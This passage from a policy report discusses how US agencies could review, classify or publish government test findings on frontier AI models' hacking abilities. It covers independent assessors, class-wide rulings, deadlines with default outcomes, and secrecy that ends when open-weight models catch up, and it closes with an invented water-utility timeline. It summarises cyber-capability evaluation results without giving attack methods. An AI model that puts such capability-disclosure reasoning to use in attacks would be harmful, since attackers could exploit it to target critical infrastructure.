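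The group wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services.

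The group concedes that its proposal would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* partly supports this. Such centres must have long-term relationships with the agencies that fund them, and these relationships are supposed to let them respond quickly to an agency's needs.

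Existing contracts shorten the preparation but not the assessment. If a centre needed ten working days after the government's own testers finished, it would use two weeks of a 30-day access period. It could instead check the tests in the months between major models, then observe the testing of each new model as it happens. That might add only a day or two per finding and would still catch a badly designed benchmark.

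A centre might save time when officials are working from a disputed report, like the Amazon report that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. An independent laboratory might have settled that dispute within a few days, well before the 19-day shutdown ended.

The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for their work. They seem well suited to finding technical mistakes but would be less reliable if the NSA wanted a particular answer.

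### One decision for a class of capability

Officials could also decide once whether a type of result must stay secret and apply that decision to every later model that produces it. For example, they might rule that testers may publish any score on a simulated office network that has no active defenders. They would reconsider only if a model did something outside that description, such as succeeding against a network with active defenders.

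A class decision would reduce the number of rulings officials have to make as well as the time each one takes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about 18 record-setting models a year, based on the eight months to mid-June 2026. If two of those models did something new, officials would have two hard decisions to make instead of 18. They could write the class decision into a guide, but a guide serves to separate the parts of a finding, while a class decision stops officials from reopening the same question for each model.

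Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, wants rules for frontier models similar to those for encryption exports. De Mooy notes that the export rules set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed secret (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a related idea to testing and calls for clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs another evaluation. OpenAI would benefit from fewer evaluations, but the idea is sensible enough if a developer releases a minor update every few weeks.

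The class is hard to define. Several laws and bills rely on the amount of computing power used in training because it is easy to measure, but De Mooy points out that a little additional training can change what a model does without crossing such a threshold. A class based on test results avoids this problem, but someone must test each model before classifying it.

A bad ruling on a class of models would affect every model in it. If officials wrongly allowed a type of result to be public, they might repeat the mistake ten times before noticing. Having rulings expire after six months would limit the damage, and any agency with new evidence could ask for an earlier review. A case-by-case system also makes mistakes, but they are harder to see because they are scattered.

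### A deadline with a default rule

Prepublication review already has target times, but no default rule sets a consequence for missing them. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued even vaguer guidance for incidents during AI training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies asked organisations to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. An organisation could take six months to do so and still claim to have followed the guidance.

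De Mooy proposes a much firmer rule for reviewing models. She notes that the GPT-5.6 restriction, which she puts at two weeks, did not specify when the period began, what justified an extension or what happened when it ended. Her rule would set a maximum period and let the developer release the model when it expired. A government that wanted to restrict the model for longer would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state its reasons.

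Reviewers would have to choose one of five outcomes and explain the choice in writing, with reference to published standards. De Mooy's list concerns releasing a model, but each outcome has a rough equivalent for publishing a finding:

| De Mooy's outcome for a model | Equivalent for a finding |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Publish everything |
| Proceed with conditions | Publish without specified details |
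| Limited deployment | Share with named recipients, such as the developer or power companies |
| Bounded delay pending additional evidence | Hold until a fixed date while officials answer a stated question |
| Restriction under an identified legal authority | Classify, naming the level, the damage feared and the event that ends secrecy |

Under a closed list of permitted decisions, an office would not be allowed to leave a report undecided. If it held a report for four months without answering, the author would at least know that it had broken a rule.

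#### What changes when the rule covers findings

Publishing an attack method is more like releasing a model's weights than releasing a closed model, because nobody can withdraw it afterward. A developer can usually withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A company that is losing sales will press for a decision about its model, but it may be happy for a bad score to stay unpublished. A default rule for findings would therefore have to take effect without a request.

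A missed deadline could not legally release information that an official has already classified, and current rules require people to protect possible secrets while an agency decides. The President could change that requirement for new test results by amending the executive order, but an order cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, so nuclear findings would have to stay outside the scheme. Releasing details that belong to a developer would require the developer's permission.

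If De Mooy's default applied only to models, a model would go on sale when reviewers ran out of time, while the finding stayed secret. The public could then face a greater risk and know less about it. The deadlines for reviewing the model and the finding should expire together. At a minimum, the government should announce that it did not finish its review.

#### When the reviewers are too few

OpenAI's plan contains a similar default. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A developer would therefore benefit if CAISI were always late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluation requirement matters only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

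Default publication of findings has the same weakness. Suppose 18 findings a year each need 20 working days of an expert's time, and the only expert works 230 days a year. The expert could review 11 or 12, so more than a third would be published without review, and one of those might contain a real secret. A deadline therefore needs enough funding for reviews that findings are rarely published by default.

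#### Comparing the two mistakes

Which default is better depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that publication would do serious damage, *H* the size of that damage, and *B* the benefit lost if officials withhold a harmless finding. Publishing at the deadline has an expected cost of p × H, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Publishing is the better default when:

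p < B / (B + H)

If wrongful publication would do nine times as much harm as wrongful secrecy, publication is better only when the chance of damage is below 10%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1%. The formula leaves out the possibility that even a dangerous finding might help defenders, so it is slightly biased towards secrecy.

A score for a model already on sale would often pass this test, because attackers could learn little from it that they could not find out themselves, but a working method for attacking hospital equipment would almost certainly fail the test. The default should therefore apply to each part of a finding separately. When the deadline passes, the score, model version and test date would become public, and the attack method would stay secret for a further fixed period.

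Officials can correct wrongful secrecy when they review a decision, so *B* is small if they must review it after 30 days and much larger if they will not do so for ten years. A short hold is therefore easier to justify than a long one, even when officials are equally unsure about the danger.

#### Would reviewers simply refuse?

Many reviewers would probably refuse a paragraph they did not understand on the last afternoon before a deadline, because approving a secret by mistake is riskier for them than refusing a harmless report. The appeals panel released 26 of 33 disputed documents in whole or in part in fiscal 2024, which suggests that many such refusals would be wrong.

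Refusing would have to take more work than it does now. The reviewer could be required to identify each passage to be withheld, describe the damage its release might cause and get a named senior official to sign. The refusal would lapse after 60 days unless the official signed again. De Mooy's proposals for the model review would also help: annual figures on outcomes and durations, a public log of extensions, an appeal to another authority, and notice to Congress or an inspector general if the reviewers fail to report. In her view, classification should protect technical findings but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

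Some officials would copy the same paragraph into every refusal. The figures would show an unusual number of refusals from their office, but somebody would still have to act on that. Even so, a quick refusal is better than silence, because an author who hears on day 10 that one table is the problem can remove it or appeal, which an author still waiting in month four cannot do.

### Secrecy that ends on a stated event

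The executive order already lets an official name an event that ends secrecy. For an AI finding, the event could be the developer fixing the weakness, or a model with published weights gaining the same capability. Once anyone can download a model with that capability, there is less reason to hide that the capability exists. Naming the event in the original decision would spare outsiders from filing a declassification request, which can take years.

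Such an event may arrive quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, estimated on 29 May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's general index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The British estimate of the lag in hacking is slightly longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short, specific tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has few such simulations.

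By default, secrecy lasts ten years unless an official names an earlier date or event. That is 17 times as long as a seven-month lag and 30 times as long as a four-month one.

#### Choosing the event

Officials should wait for an open model to pass the actual test rather than time their decisions by the average lag, which changes over time and varies by test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025, whereas AISI saw it narrow on cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

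Officials would also have to decide what counts as passing the test. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July, completed it in one of ten. If officials had kept the April result secret until an open model completed the attack once, the secrecy could have ended after 111 days, but it would have continued if they had required three completions.

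Requiring only one success instead of three makes false alarms more likely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only about a 1% chance of at least three. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would fall short of three successes nearly four times in ten. More attempts would reduce both errors. Officials could also set a fixed date, so that secrecy would end after nine months even if no open model had passed.

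Somebody has to watch for the event, or the finding may stay secret long after it happens. The team that ran the original test is the natural choice, since it can repeat the test on each new open model. The Kimi assessment suggests this might take a week.

#### Why defenders cannot wait for it

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren argues that it no longer makes much difference whether one company restricts its best hacking model. He agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that governments can no longer keep such capabilities out of the wrong hands. That supports ending secrecy about the capabilities, but intelligence about a particular group of attackers may stay sensitive, and a published method could still save an attacker weeks of work.

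AISI treats the lag before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders would lose all of that time if the warning stayed secret until the lag ended. If the lag is four months (about 17 weeks) and a repair takes ten weeks, operators need the warning within seven weeks. They should therefore get a usable warning early, through a tear line, and the remaining details should become public when the stated event occurs.

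### One finding, day by day

In this invented case, government testers finish testing a model on the day its developer releases it. The model took over a simulated water company's network in four of ten attempts. Their report contains the score, an attack method devised by government staff and one sentence from a secret intelligence assessment. The developer releases a successor after 56 days, the median interval.

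On the serial route, the testers have no guide and no authority to classify. An agency takes its full 30 days to decide. Three other agencies then review the public version one after another, each taking 15 working days, the target in the intelligence directive. On the other route, the agencies agree on a guide and a report template before the test, and a reviewer with delegated authority works with the team.

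| Day | Serial review | Guide agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test ends. The testers protect the whole result. | Test ends. The reviewer confirms which parts are secret. |
| 1 | The testers start writing. | The developer's engineers get the unclassified prompts that the model should have refused. |
| 3 | | Water companies get advice to disable remote access. |
| 7 | The testers send the result to an agency that can classify it. | The testers publish the score. One technique outside the guide goes to a panel. |
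| 28 | | The panel keeps the technique secret until the developer fixes the weakness, or until day 120. |
| 37 | The agency classifies the method and the intelligence, but not the score. | |
| 38 | The public version goes to the first of three agencies. | |
| 56 | The successor comes out. The first agency still has the text. | The successor comes out. The testers run the same test on it. |
| 59 | The second agency gets the text. | |
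| 63 | | The testers publish the successor's score. |
| 80 | The third agency gets the text. | |
| 101 | The third agency replies. | |
| 108 | The public version appears, and water companies get their first warning. | |
| 120 | | Secrecy about the technique ends at the latest. |

On the serial route, the public reads the score 52 days after the successor's release, even though every agency meets its time limit. With the guide, the public reads it 49 days before that release.

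Parallel referral alone would move the score's release from day 108, the date under serial referral, to day 66, which is still ten days too late. If the first agency also decided in a week instead of 30 days, the score would come out on day 43. Ordinary improvements to the existing process could therefore be enough, if several agencies made them at the same time.

The table does not include the time needed to write the guide. If five agencies needed 90 days to agree on one and began only when the test ended, the first score would appear around day 90, long after the successor model was released. To avoid that delay, the agencies would have to start writing the guide before they knew which model they would test.

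The invented score was also an easy case, because models had broken into simulated networks before. If the score itself had revealed a new kind of attack, the whole report would have gone to the panel, and the public would have heard nothing until day 28 at the earliest. A panel as unsure as the bird-flu board might have taken longer than the model's 56 days.
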